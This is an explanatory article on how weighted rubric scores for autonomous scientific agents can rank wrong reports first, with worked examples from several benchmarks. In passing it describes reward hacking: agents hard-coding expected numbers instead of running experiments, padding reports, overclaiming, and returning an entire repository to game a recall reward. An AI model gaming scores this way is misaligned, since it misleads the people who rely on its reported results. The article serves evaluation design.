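# Weighted rubric scores for autonomous scientific agents and the behaviour they reward

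## What a weighted rubric score is and how it can rank a wrong answer first

An autonomous scientific agent is an AI system that carries out a research task, from the instruction to the reported conclusion, with little or no human help. Most are language models with tools for running code, searching the literature and sometimes operating laboratory instruments. In *An AI Scientist Benchmark*, Rowstron and Chadha of the British funding agency ARIA describe a loop in which the system generates hypotheses, designs experiments, runs them, processes the results and starts again. According to the survey *Autonomous Agents for Scientific Discovery* (2025), one reason to build these agents is that human researchers struggle to search very large spaces of hypotheses systematically and to interpret all the data that modern research produces.

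Researchers compare AI systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. In *ResearchClawBench* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, an agent receives a task description, related papers and the raw data behind a published study, but not the study itself. It must submit code, figures and a research report. *TwinLab-Bench* (Wan and Zhu, 2026) gives the agent a simulated laboratory that draws on the records of a real one. The agent describes each experiment in ordinary language, spends part of a limited budget to run it, reads the result, and finally submits its conclusions.

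An answer key is enough to mark an exam with one right answer per question, but research reports are harder to mark that way. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ResearchRubrics* that open-ended research questions often have no single correct answer, and that the reports are long and differ widely. In *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) used 178 requests that real users had sent to a commercial scientific agent. Such requests typically come without a validated reference answer.

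Even when the correct result is known, checking the result alone is not enough. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) ask agents to reproduce a figure from a published paper and compare the result with the original. But an agent could write the expected numbers into its code and never run the experiment, so they also grade the experiment behind the figure.

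### The parts of the score

A rubric is a written list of criteria, or things to check, for marking a piece of work. Each criterion has a weight, a number for how much it should count. A judge, who may be a person, a program or a language model, marks how far the work meets each criterion. A formula called the combining rule then turns the marks into one number, the composite score.

One rubric from Sharma and colleagues is for a report on whether social media has done society more good or harm. A report gets 5 points for covering at least five areas of society and 3 for mentioning a policy response, and loses 4 for making blanket claims without citations. Their sample report covers the areas, mentions no policy response and partly commits the fault, so a judge who can give half marks gives it 5 + 0 − 2 = 3 out of a possible 8. A judge who can only answer yes or no counts the partial fault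 as no fault and gives the same report 5.

Outcome criteria cover whether the result is right, and process criteria cover how the agent did or reported the work. Process criteria include whether a reader can trace each claim, whether anything is missing, and what the work cost. Wan and Zhu often write one of each type for the same finding. A conclusion item checks that the report states the correct answer, and a verification item checks that the agent reached it from evidence it obtained in that run. *GroundEval* (2026) scores the answer and the path to it separately, then combines the two scores.

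Good process and task success usually go together, but not always. *ClawTrack* (2026) scored four aspects of how agents worked across 13,641 trials, and successful trials had higher process scores overall. But one agent earned a perfect task score with a process score of 0.38, because it found the answer by chance after a long series of irrelevant searches. Another kept to its goal and used its information well in the early turns, but then delivered an unverified output and failed.

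The most familiar combining rule is the weighted sum. With n criteria, weights w₁ to wₙ that add up to 1, and marks s₁ to sₙ between 0 and 1, the composite score is

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

If the weights do not add up to 1, dividing the weighted sum by their total keeps the score on the same scale, as *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) does for its research agents. OpenEnv, a toolkit for building the environments in which agents train, has the formula built in as WeightedSum, according to Hugging Face's documentation page *Rubrics*. The programmer supplies a list of checks and a list of weights. The page's example gives a weight of 0.7 to passing software tests and 0.3 to coding style. The toolkit also has other rules, including a gate, which sets the score to zero when a condition fails.

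A plain weighted sum has no such condition, so high marks on some criteria can make up for a low mark on another, and a lost tenth of a point counts the same whichever criterion it came from. Sharma and colleagues note that this makes the total ambiguous. An overall score of 60% may belong to a report with dangerous gaps in its essentials or to a sound one that lacks polish.

### Comparing agents and training them

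People use composite scores for two purposes, the first of which is to compare agents. A benchmark ranks several agents, and someone reads the ranking to decide which agent to use or which design to develop further. If the ranking is wrong, that person picks the wrong agent, but the agents themselves don't change.

The second purpose is training. In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The score is the reward, so an error in it affects the agent's later behaviour, including on tasks that nobody scores.

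The same rubric can be used to train an agent and to evaluate it. Falck and colleagues mark how closely the new figure matches the original, how well the work supports the paper's claim, whether the experiment implements what the paper describes, how well the agent used its computing budget, and whether it acted with integrity. They average the five marks, train their agent Faraday on the result, and use the same kind of judge to compare Faraday with other systems. Hugging Face presents it as a convenience that one rubric object can supply both the training reward and the evaluation. But an evaluation that uses the training rubric will miss any flaw in it that the agent has learned to exploit. As an outside check, Falck and colleagues also collected 117 rankings from 20 human experts, who used their own judgement of what a faithful replication looks like.

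The target is what people want, in this case correct and honest science, and the proxy is what they measure and reward in its place. *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* says that for the grand challenges of science, the numerical objectives scientists give to agents may be only "imperfect proxies". *Dr.Credit* (2026) uses a plainly rough proxy. It trains research agents on a reward that gives 0.70 to report quality under a rubric, 0.15 to citations, and 0.05 each to format, number of search calls and report length. The marks for searches and length simply rise with the count until they reach a cap.

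Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart formulated for monetary policy in 1975, is the observation that a measure tends to become less useful as a measure once people or systems are rewarded for it. For example, longer reports may well be more thorough when their writers gain nothing by length. Once length earns marks, an agent can pad its report, and length becomes a weaker sign of thoroughness. Reward hacking is when an agent raises the rewarded score while making no progress towards the target or moving away from it, whether or not it intends to deceive.

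The arithmetic of a weighted sum can also put agents in the wrong order even when they have never seen the rubric and are working in good faith.

### A wrong report in first place

The following example is invented. Its weights and exact set of five criteria do not come from any published benchmark, but most of the criteria closely resemble ones in real rubrics.

- Accuracy (0.35): whether the reported conclusion is right.
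- Integrity (0.20): whether the agent reports truthfully what it did, so that a reader can trace each claim to a record.
- Detail (0.15): how fully the report describes methods, settings and results.
- Efficiency (0.15): how little time, money and material the agent used.
- Optimality (0.15): how close the sequence of steps came to the best plan available, as far as the judge can tell.

Accuracy is the only outcome criterion. The other four are process criteria, and together they carry 0.65 of the weight.

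*DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark on real biological data, includes a task in which the agent has to find the regions of a genome that carry a certain chemical mark on the proteins that package DNA. This mark covers broad stretches, but the default setting of the analysis software looks for narrow peaks. With that setting, the program runs without an error and returns a result that looks complete, but the broad regions are broken into fragments and the total marked area is too small.

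Suppose one agent accepts the default. It follows a standard plan, logs every step, spends little and writes a full report, and every sentence about what it did is true. Its conclusion is wrong. A second agent notices the fragments, tries several settings, wastes computing time, forgets to log some of its runs and writes a thin report with the right answer. A third looks briefly at the data and says honestly that it has no result. A judge might mark them like this:

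| Criterion | Weight | Correct but untidy | Tidy but wrong | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.35 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrity | 0.20 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Detail | 0.15 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| Efficiency | 0.15 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| Optimality | 0.15 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| **Composite score** | | **0.635** | **0.65** | **0.35** |

The untidy agent scores 0.35 for accuracy and 0.12, 0.06, 0.045 and 0.06 on the other criteria, for a total of 0.635. The tidy agent scores zero for accuracy and full marks on the other criteria, for a total of 0.65, so it ranks first. Comparing agents by these scores makes the tidy one look like the better scientist, and training on them would reinforce reports like its own.

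A careful judge could give these marks. Each is defensible for its own criterion, including full marks for integrity, since the tidy agent made an honest mistake. The rubric that Huang and colleagues use for this kind of task is less likely to rank a wrong answer first. It averages marks for correct results, recognising the problem, choosing a suitable method and drawing conclusions that respect the limits of the analysis. An agent that overlooks the wrong setting could lose marks on all four, whereas under the invented rubric it loses marks only for accuracy.

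### The condition for the wrong answer to win

The general condition follows from subtracting one score from the other. Let the right report have marks r₁ to rₙ and the wrong report marks q₁ to qₙ, with accuracy as criterion 1. Then

S(wrong) − S(right) = w₂(q₂ − r₂) + … + wₙ(qₙ − rₙ) − w₁(r₁ − q₁)

The wrong report ranks first exactly when this difference is above zero, that is, when

w₁(r₁ − q₁) < w₂(q₂ − r₂) + … + wₙ(qₙ − rₙ)

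The wrong answer ranks first when the accuracy weight times the accuracy gap is smaller than the weighted sum of the other gaps. In the example, the weighted accuracy gap is 0.35 × 1 = 0.35, and the weighted sum of the other gaps is 0.20 × 0.4 + 0.15 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.7 + 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.365.

Small changes would reverse this narrow win. An integrity mark of 0.7 instead of 0.6 would put the untidy agent ahead, as would an accuracy weight of 0.36 with the other weights reduced in proportion. The overlap between the scores of right and wrong answers is a more durable problem. Because a right answer guarantees only 0.35 and a wrong one can reach 0.65, a correct report outranks a perfectly tidy wrong one only if it earns more than 0.30 of the 0.65 available for process, and the untidy agent earned 0.285.

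The accuracy weight needed to stop a less accurate report from ranking first depends on how far apart the two reports are in accuracy. If one is fully right and the other fully wrong, any weight above one half is enough, because the accuracy gap is 1 and the gap on any other criterion is at most 1. If the reports are partly right, the less accurate one can still win, even when the main criterion has a much larger weight. *ADAPT for Science* (2026) describes a system for scientific optimisation that bases 70% of the score on the quality of the final solution and 10% each on stability, improvement over the starting point and early progress. Its instructions call the three smaller parts "tie-breakers, not substitutes", but the formula lets them make up for lower quality. A candidate with full marks on all three could trail by 0.42 on quality and still beat a candidate with none, since it would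 lose 0.294 points on quality (0.7 × 0.42) and gain 0.30 on the other three. Such an extreme case is unlikely, because improvement and early progress themselves depend on finding good solutions.

The weight of one criterion can also understate how well a rubric protects against ranking a wrong answer first. In *MagTrace*, Sun and Peng (2026) grade an agent that searches the literature for a material's magnetic order, the pattern in which its magnetic moments point. Correctness has 45% of the weight, detail has 25%, citation integrity has 15%, and the remaining 15% depends on whether the agent's most confident answer is a current one. That last criterion also measures the outcome, so outcome criteria make up 60% of the weight. Sun and Peng score detail only for orders that match the answer key, so a wrong order cannot earn marks for detail.

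*GroundEval*, by contrast, deliberately gives the path more weight than the answer in tasks where a valid path to the evidence is the main point. Its recommended weight for the answer is between 0.30 and 0.50. In those tasks, a wrong answer with a perfect path outscores a right answer with a worthless one. This reversal is a defect only when the score is presented as ranking agents by whether they got the science right.

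In practice, some reports do look better than they are. Brueckner and colleagues had three language models judge 1,602 runs on a scale where 8 means work a scientist would accept with minor edits. Communication averaged 7.33 and scientific accuracy 6.22, and all nine models scored lower on accuracy than on communication. In *ResearchClawBench*, all seven agents scored above 70 out of 100 for professionalism, which was marked separately, while the best agent averaged 21.5 on the rubric for scientific content. These averages do not show how often a wrong report beats a right one, but the gaps are in the direction required for that to happen.

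The third agent in the example, which has no result, comes last with 0.35. Like the tidy agent, it gets zero for accuracy, because this rubric does not distinguish a false conclusion from no conclusion. An agent therefore scores 0.30 more for writing up a wrong answer in full than for admitting that it has no answer. Real schemes can penalise the error. Sun and Peng subtract more for a wrong order the more confidently the agent stated it, and *Bio Experiment Environment*, Ev3Dev's hackathon project that simulates biology experiments, deducts half a point for each confident claim that is false. Huang and colleagues instead give partial credit to an agent that declines, for a good reason, to propose a hypothesis.

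## What each criterion measures and how it can be met without being right

### Accuracy

Some benchmarks, such as the one in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026), don't deduct marks for a false answer. Rowstron and Chadha put an agent called Albert into five simulated worlds, for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal inference. The laws of these worlds differ from those on Earth, so an agent can't recall them and has to experiment. Each world has about five hidden rules, and Albert has up to 24 hours to look for them with three to six simulated instruments before submitting a theory. Language models count the rules that the theory states exactly, and people check many of the results. Rowstron and Chadha run each model three times per world, keep the best run, add up the rules and scale the total to between 0 and 1.

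This count is easy to interpret, but it ignores false rules. As Rowstron and Chadha note, an agent that finds three rules and invents two more may score the same as one that finds only the three. Overclaiming therefore carries no penalty, and adding a speculative rule with a one-in-ten chance of being right raises the expected count by a tenth of a rule. Keeping only the best run is also lenient, because an agent that solves a world once and fails twice ranks level with one that solves it every time. Rowstron and Chadha would like future versions to penalise false rules and to test whether agents estimate their own uncertainty accurately.

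In *FIRE-Bench* (2026), where agents try to rediscover the findings of published papers, false claims do lower the score. A language model splits the agent's conclusion into separate claims and compares them with the paper's. Precision is the share of the agent's claims that are correct, recall is the share of the paper's claims that the agent found, and the F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two. Suppose there are five rules to find. An agent that states three of them and nothing else has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.6 and an F1 of 0.75. If it adds two invented rules, its precision and F1 both fall to 0.6.

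F1's penalty for a wrong claim is modest, though. If an agent makes C claims, T of them correct, and there are N findings to discover, F1 equals 2T/(C + N). Adding a claim with probability p of being right raises the expected score whenever p is greater than T/(C + N), which is half the current F1. So the careful agent with an F1 of 0.75 gains on average from adding any guess that is more than 37.5% likely to be true, including some that are probably false.

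A scoring rule is called proper if an agent gets its best expected score by reporting what it believes. *SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) uses such a rule. The agent heats a plate of unknown material, fits a heat-conduction simulator to the temperature readings and reports three properties of the plate, each with a range that it is 95% sure contains the true value. In some tasks the simulator leaves out part of the physics, such as the effect of a glued joint inside the plate, and nobody tells the agent. Weston and colleagues know the true values exactly because the "real" plate is a more detailed simulation.

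For a range from l to u and a true value y, all on a base-10 logarithmic scale, the interval score is

interval score = (u − l) + 40 × (distance by which the range misses y)

Lower is better. If the true thermal conductivity k is 0.70, four possible reports score as follows:

| Reported range for k | Contains 0.70? | Interval score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.68 to 0.72 | yes | 0.025 |
| 0.35 to 1.40 | yes | 0.60 |
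| 0.80 to 1.75 | no | 2.66 |
| 1.15 to 1.25 | no | 8.66 |

The range from 0.80 to 1.75 has a logarithmic width of 0.34 and misses the true value by 0.058, so its penalty is 0.34 + 40 × 0.058 = 2.66. A wide range that contains the true value receives less than a quarter of that penalty, and a narrow range in the wrong place receives the largest.

The factor of 40 makes the score proper for 95% ranges. Suppose an agent moves the upper end of its range outwards by a tiny amount d. The extra width worsens the score by d, but the move improves it by 40d if the true value lies beyond that end. Widening therefore improves the expected score as long as the chance of this is above 1 in 40, or 2.5%. The same holds at the lower end. The best range leaves a 2.5% chance beyond each end, so an agent does best by reporting its honest 95% range, not a wider or narrower one.

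Claude Opus 5.5 actually reported the range from 0.80 to 1.75. The material's conductivity rose with temperature, but the simulator held it constant, and Opus ran only experiments that heated the sample hard. Extending its own two fits back to zero heating would have given 0.71, but it reported 1.2 as its best estimate. GPT-6 Astra added gentler experiments and reported a range from 0.68 to 0.72. Across all the held-out tasks with missing physics, Opus's ranges at its default setting contained the truth in 62% of cases, against 94% for Astra and 99% for Claude Fable 5.2. The score detected this overconfidence, but when Weston and colleagues told Opus and two smaller Claude models to widen their ranges, neither the scores nor the share of ranges containing the truth changed.

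Other measures of accuracy would not have revealed the problem. If a criterion only counts how many ranges contain the truth, an agent can meet it by making every range very wide. A close fit to the data is not enough either, because a wrong simulator can fit well. Correctly predicting a further measurement is also a weak test here. Astra and the current Claude models all did so within their stated range in every episode with missing physics, even when they got the material's properties wrong.

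An agent can also be right without having found anything out. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested agents on 18 questions about single-cell biology from an existing benchmark. Claude agents answered 95% correctly with the data and 83% without it, using prior knowledge or ruling out the other options. Only 41% of the answers were both correct and grounded in the evidence supplied. Recall may be good enough for someone who only wants the answer, but the 95% is misleading as a guide to how the agent will do on a question that nobody has answered yet.

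### Integrity

Integrity criteria are needed. In Brueckner and colleagues' benchmark, judges recorded overclaiming in 31.4% of assessments, more often than any other fault. But the definition of integrity varies between benchmarks.

*EXP-Bench* (2025), a set of 461 tasks based on AI research papers, checks whether the agent kept to the rules. A monitor first searches the agent's logs for signs that it opened the source paper, switched to another version of the code, or used fake or hard-coded data in place of real experiments. An agent that runs a badly designed experiment and reports it truthfully passes this check, so other criteria have to catch the bad design.

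Elsewhere, integrity means traceability, as it does in the invented rubric. *TRUTHINSIGHTBENCH* (2026) gives agents a neutral research goal and the data behind a published study, and lets them decide what to claim. A language model marks each claim out of 100. Evidence auditability is worth 45 points and covers whether the data, analysis, results and final claim form a consistent chain that a reader can check. It has the largest weight because a discovery first needs direct support from the data at hand. Robustness and control tests are worth 15 points each, and the remaining 25 cover novelty, confirmation on other data and whether a future test could refute the claim.

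Agents earn points for traceability much more easily than the rest. Four coding agents running on the same language model earned 78% to 81% of the auditability points but only 11% to 16% of the points for control tests. These tests check, for example, whether a simpler explanation would do or whether the analysis still finds the effect in data with no signal.

One *TRUTHINSIGHTBENCH* task uses measurements of how long electrons take to leave a molecule after light hits it. The curves contain sharp spikes that look like a new physical resonance but are an artifact of the interpolation method. An agent that claims to have found a new resonance can correctly trace the claim to the dataset, the script and the figure, even though the claim is false. To discover the error, it would have to try other interpolation methods and check whether the spikes remain.

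The benchmark's developers reply that good process cannot inflate the score on its own, because the auditability points require that the results support the claim. They also deduct 5 points, up to a total of 10, for each claim that the agent's own results or a recalculation clearly contradict. This protects well against a report that departs from its log, but less well when the log accurately records a misleading analysis, because repeating that analysis gives the same misleading result.

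A claim can also earn points for auditability alone. The task score includes 60% of the mark for the report's best claim, and a claim with at least 40 points also earns a bonus, worth 4 points for the first such claim. A claim with full marks for auditability and zero for everything else has 45 points. If it were the best claim in a report, it would add 27 points plus the 4-point bonus, for a total of 31, compared with averages of between 58 and 60 for the four agents.

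If integrity is the share of claims that a reader can trace, an agent can raise it by leaving out claims that can't be traced. A report with eight traceable claims out of ten scores 0.8, and deleting the other two raises the score to 1. This improves the report if the two claims were unfounded, but makes it worse if they were true and only lacked a log. The untidy agent in the running example could have improved its integrity mark of 0.6 by not mentioning the runs it forgot to log, even if a reader would want to know which settings had failed. *TRUTHINSIGHTBENCH* partly offsets this by giving marks for a second claim and for the number of well-supported claims.

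Citations can have the same problem. In Sun and Peng's rubric, each magnetic order gets the credit of its best citation, but drops to zero if any cited paper doesn't exist or has an abstract that contradicts the claim. Once an order has one citation with full credit, a second can't raise its score but can reduce it to zero. The rule is still justified, because when the language model answered from memory, 17% of the abstracts that the judge could read contradicted the claim, and checking only that a paper exists would have let those citations through. A claim that only the full text contradicts can still pass.

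### Detail

Scientists often cannot use an answer that is correct but vague. In Sun and Peng's field, "antiferromagnetic" correctly describes many materials, but to start a calculation a physicist also needs the propagation vector, which specifies how the magnetic pattern repeats through the crystal. The detail score therefore gives 40% of its marks for how precisely the agent names the type of magnetic order, 32% for the propagation vector, 16% for the unit cell and 12% for a symmetry label.

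Only an order that matches the answer key can earn these marks, but this rule leaves a loophole, which shows up when Sun and Peng compare three versions of the same language model:

| Version | Correctness | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from memory | 0.536 | 0.721 |
| Reads abstracts from one search | 0.743 | 0.411 |
| Searches repeatedly and reads papers | 0.874 | 0.730 |

The model that answers from memory scores as well on detail as the full agent, although it is right far less often. Its detail average covers only the 15 of 18 materials on which it matched an order, and leaves out the three that it got wrong or declined to answer. An agent that does well on a few materials and fails on the rest can therefore have an excellent detail score. Counting every failure as zero detail would prevent this, but Sun and Peng did not want to penalize the same failure three times, since it already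 lowers the scores for correctness and for the most confident answer.

An unconditional reward for coverage can encourage agents to return irrelevant material. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes a benchmark in which agents had to find the relevant material in a code repository. Its scoring at one point included a reward based on recall, the share of relevant material that the agent returned. An agent could earn a perfect 1.0 by returning the entire repository. Jarmak withdrew the reward after one day and made F1 the default, which also penalises irrelevant material. If 10 files out of 10,000 are relevant, returning all 10,000 gives a recall of 1 but an F1 of about 0.002.

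A research report can exploit recall in the same way, by mentioning every finding that might be on the judge's list. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) compares agents' conclusions with those of systematic reviews of medical evidence. Recall is the share of the review's conclusions that the agent covered. Precision is the share of the agent's facts that the review supports, multiplied by one minus the share that it contradicts. If a report states ten facts and the review supports eight, precision is 0.8 when the review doesn't address the other two, and 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 when it contradicts them. The final score is again F1, so a report scores poorly if it lists many doubtful facts or states only one safe one.

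Jarmak warns that penalizing volume only changes which strategies score well. An agent might then return too little, compress its answer aggressively or shape the text to suit the evaluator.

### Efficiency

People who pay for experiments have good reason to want a criterion that discourages waste, since spending more doesn't always help. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) compared two agents at several levels of reasoning effort and found that, for a given agent, higher cost did not consistently go with better quality.

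The simplest efficiency criterion rewards the agent for leaving resources unused. The code file *reward function*, from a small open-source environment for training agents on simulated particle physics, computes an efficiency bonus as the average share of money, beam data and time left over. An agent that runs no experiments gets the full bonus, just as the agent in the running example gets full marks for efficiency despite having no result.

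Suppose the invented rubric marks efficiency in the same way. An agent has a result and wonders whether to repeat the main experiment, which would use a tenth of the budget. Its efficiency mark would fall by 0.1 and its composite score by 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.015. Accuracy has a weight of 0.35, so if the other marks stay the same, the replication pays only when it raises the expected accuracy mark by more than

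0.015 / 0.35 ≈ 0.043

or 4.3 percentage points. If the accuracy mark is either 0 or 1, this is the increase needed in the agent's chance of submitting the right answer. An agent that is 96% sure can't gain that much even from a perfect check. With a check that lets the agent find and correct half of its errors, replication pays only if the chance of error is above 8.6%. The bar rises further if the judge sees the repeat as a wasted step. Losing 0.1 on optimality as well would double the required gain to 8.6 points.

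The rubric also gives no credit for discovering that a result is wrong. Suppose the replication shows this, but the agent has no budget left to find the right result. Its accuracy mark stays at zero, it loses 0.015 for running the check, and if it honestly withdraws the result, it loses marks for detail and optimality as well. Yet the replication could have been the project's most useful experiment for other scientists, who might otherwise have built on the false result.

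A real benchmark has to decide how much each experiment reduces the score. In a second task from Rowstron and Chadha, Albert mixes 40 base compounds to make the best possible alloy. The first 15 experiments carry no penalty, and each later one reduces the score. The readings are noisy, but the final score uses the alloy's true quality, so an agent that trusts one lucky reading may submit a poor material. Repeating a promising measurement helps to avoid this mistake, but after the first 15 experiments each repeat also reduces the score.

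When agents could write their own code, Gemini 3.1 ran about 159 experiments on average and GPT-5.4 about 35. Those averages imply roughly 144 experiments beyond the free ones for Gemini 3.1 and 20 for GPT-5.4. Gemini 3.1 also found the better alloy on average. Whether that alloy was worth the extra experiments depends on the price of an experiment, which would vary between laboratories. A ranking with a single efficiency penalty applies the same trade-off for every reader.

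Dividing the score by the time or money spent avoids having to decide how much score each minute or dollar is worth, but it creates a worse problem because it can favour fast agents that score poorly. An agent that scores 0.2 in 10 minutes has a higher score per minute than one that scores 0.8 in an hour. Rowstron and Chadha report such a ratio for Albert and warn that a fast model with shallow theories may look efficient on easy tasks. Weston and colleagues decided against a ratio of intelligence to dollars because a cheap setting that is right half the time would rank first, and nobody can tell an overconfident model's wrong answers from its right ones.

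An efficiency criterion can penalise the effort that makes an answer correct. In their data, moving Opus 5.5 from its default setting to its second-highest level of reasoning effort raised the share of its ranges that contained the truth from 62% to 97% on tasks with missing physics. Its typical output also grew from about 3,500 to 47,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), and the cost of an episode rose from $0.14 to $1.54. But token use alone does not show whether a model worked carefully, since Qwen3.8, a smaller model, typically wrote about 70,000 tokens and still had only 38% of its ranges right.

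A high score for speed can also offset low scores on other criteria. *An Agentic Evaluation Framework for AI-Generated Scientific Code in PETSc* (2026) scores programs that use PETSc, a software library for solving scientific equations. The paper acknowledges that a program can get a moderate composite score by passing the gates and running quickly while ignoring good PETSc practice, so it reports the score for each category next to the total.

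Some benchmarks do not deduct points for each experiment. *Autonomous Science Bench* (2026) gives each agent a fixed number of experiments and grades the outcome with two gates. In one task, on enzymes that cut DNA or RNA, the agent has four rounds of 96 experiments to search 20,000 designs. An agent gains nothing by leaving experiments unused, so the only drawback of repeating a measurement is losing the chance to test another design. *PrimeScientist* (2026) lists the best reward and the number of research attempts in separate columns, so readers can weigh one against the other. *ADAPT for Science* rewards early progress but also gives a score of zero to any candidate that exceeds its budget.

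### Optimality

A judge can score optimality only if the best plan is known. That is possible when researchers have already measured everything, but new research has no such archive. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) tests a laboratory agent on an archived plate of chemical samples. The agent chooses which samples to look at and receives the stored measurements only for those. The evaluators compare the number of measurements with the number needed to cover the whole plate, and check whether the agent measured and reported the best condition. Even with an archive, an agent can look ideal through luck if it picks the best sample first and stops, although it has no way to know that the others are worse.

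Most rubrics have to rely on an expected plan instead, and it is unclear how many points an agent should lose for departing from it. *AgentAudit* (2026) combines ten scores into a total out of 100. It gives its lowest weight, 0.06, to execution integrity, treating drift from the expected path as a sign of lower quality but not an outright failure. By weight alone, an agent that strays completely would lose at most 6 points. But the framework also caps the total at 30 if execution integrity falls below a critical level, so an agent with a sound but very unusual method could lose far more. *GroundEval* is more tolerant and checks whether the agent followed a valid path to the evidence.

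Different methods can produce equally good answers. In Weston and colleagues' tasks with missing physics, GPT-6 Astra usually designed experiments in which the flawed simulator was still accurate, heating the sample gently in 70% of episodes. Opus 5.5 at maximum effort did so in only 18%. Opus instead worked out which of its existing data it could trust and based its estimates on those. Its ranges contained the truth in 93% of cases, against 94% for Astra at its default setting, and the interval scores showed no detectable difference. A rubric with Astra's plan as its reference would still have marked Opus down for using a different method.

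An agent can also carry out the recommended step without achieving its purpose, and a judge with a checklist would still credit the step. Sonnet 5.5, a smaller Claude model, ran the recommended gentle experiment in 48 episodes. In 37 of them, it then based its final estimate on data that the simulator could not explain, and only 49% of its ranges in those episodes contained the truth.

The safest way to score well on optimality is to follow the plan the judge expects. The tidy agent in the running example did so, while each extra setting the untidy agent tried took it further from the standard plan. *TRUTHINSIGHTBENCH* removes this pressure by hiding the original study's method from the agent and giving no credit for following it.

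Reference answers, like reference plans, can also go out of date. For the material Ba₂YReO₆, Sun and Peng's answer key follows an older study that found magnetic transitions at 45 and 20 kelvin. Their agent found a 2025 study that put the transition at 31 kelvin and made this its most confident answer. The scoring program treated the two results as different phases, so the agent lost the mark for its top answer in five of six runs.

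## Why the written weights are not the weights that decide the ranking

The weights written in a rubric can be a poor guide to how much each criterion affects the ranking. In the invented rubric, accuracy has a weight of 0.35 and efficiency 0.15, but this doesn't mean that accuracy affects the ranking more than twice as much. The problem is familiar from composite indicators, which rank countries, hospitals or schools by combining several measurements. In *Ratings and rankings*, Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) examined six such indices, including the Human Development Index, and found that a component's nominal weight, the one in the formula, hardly ever matched its effective weight, meaning its actual influence on the result.

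### Weights as exchange rates

In a weighted sum, the ratio of two weights determines how much of a loss in one mark a gain in the other can offset. With weights of 0.15 for efficiency and 0.35 for accuracy, an agent that raises its efficiency mark from 0 to 1 can lose 0.43 (0.15/0.35) from its accuracy mark and keep the same composite score. If the task is to find five hidden rules and accuracy is the share found, the agent can miss two more rules and still score slightly higher, because it gains 0.15 for efficiency and loses only 0.14 for accuracy.

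People who set weights rarely think of them as trade-offs between components. Paruolo and colleagues describe a common method in which experts divide 100 tokens among the components, giving more to the more important ones. An expert who puts 35 tokens on accuracy and 15 on efficiency has expressed a view about importance, but may never have considered whether an efficient experiment makes up for two missing rules.

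The exchange rate also depends on how the rubric turns raw measurements into marks. If the efficiency mark is the share of a $100 budget left over, saving $10 offsets a loss of 0.043 in accuracy, as in the earlier replication example. Many indices use min–max scaling instead:

mark = (value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

The cost scale is reversed, so the cheapest agent gets 1 and the most expensive gets 0. If the agents spend between $40 and $60, a saving of $10 is now half the scale, which adds 0.075 to the composite score and offsets a loss of 0.214 in accuracy. The nominal weight is still 0.15, but each dollar saved now offsets five times as much lost accuracy.

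With min–max scaling, the exchange rate can depend on which other agents take part. Suppose agent A scores 0.10 higher than agent B on accuracy but costs $10 more, with all else equal. A gains 0.035 for accuracy and loses 0.075 for cost, so B ranks higher. Then an agent that spends $140 joins the comparison and widens the cost range to $100. A now loses only 0.015 for its extra cost and moves ahead of B, although neither agent has changed. Fixed end points, such as zero and the full budget, prevent this.

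### How spread changes a criterion's influence

A criterion can only separate agents that differ on it. The standard deviation measures how far marks typically lie from their average. Suppose it is 0.05 for accuracy, because the agents are about equally accurate, and 0.30 for efficiency. Multiplying each by its weight shows how much the criterion typically moves the composite score:

- Accuracy: 0.35 × 0.05 = 0.0175
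- Efficiency: 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045

Efficiency moves the score about 2.6 times as much as accuracy, despite having less than half the weight. If the two sets of marks are unrelated and roughly bell-shaped, and the agents tie on everything else, the more efficient of two randomly chosen agents ranks higher 88% of the time and the more accurate one 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If all the agents had the same accuracy mark, accuracy would have no effect on the order, even with a weight of 0.99.

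A real scoring scheme has a similar mismatch. *GRACE-DS* (Tsymbalov, Epifanov and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that build predictive models from tables of data. Its reward gives a weight of 0.55 to the model's performance, 0.30 to the quality of the code and working process, and 0.15 to the plan. The paper compared seven ways of organising the agent's work, with 480 runs of each. Across these workflows, the average contribution of the code term ranged only from 0.274 to 0.282, while that of the plan term ranged from 0.105 to 0.141. The plan therefore separated the workflows more than the code did, despite having half the weight. Performance, which had the largest weight, also had the largest influence here, with average contributions from 0.414 to 0.514.

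Putting all criteria on a range from 0 to 1 does not give them the same spread, as Paruolo and colleagues point out. Standardising does, by subtracting the average from each mark and dividing by the standard deviation. But a standardised mark depends on the group being marked, so scores from two editions of a benchmark are hard to compare if the average or spread has changed. Standardising also works less well when a few marks are extreme. In the example above, it would increase the influence of accuracy sixfold relative to efficiency, which would be a mistake if the small differences in accuracy were mostly luck.

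### How correlated criteria count twice

Equal spread is not enough if some criteria rise and fall together. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, shows why. For a composite score S with weights wᵢ and marks sᵢ,

V(S) = the sum of wᵢ²V(sᵢ) over all criteria + 2 × the sum of wᵢwⱼcov(sᵢ, sⱼ) over all pairs

The covariance, cov, is positive when agents that do well on one criterion tend to do well on the other, and negative when they tend to do badly on it. A standard formula for the effective weight, which Paruolo and colleagues trace to work on psychological testing from 1968, takes these links into account:

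effective weight of criterion i = wᵢcov(sᵢ, S) / V(S)

The effective weights of all the criteria add up to 1.

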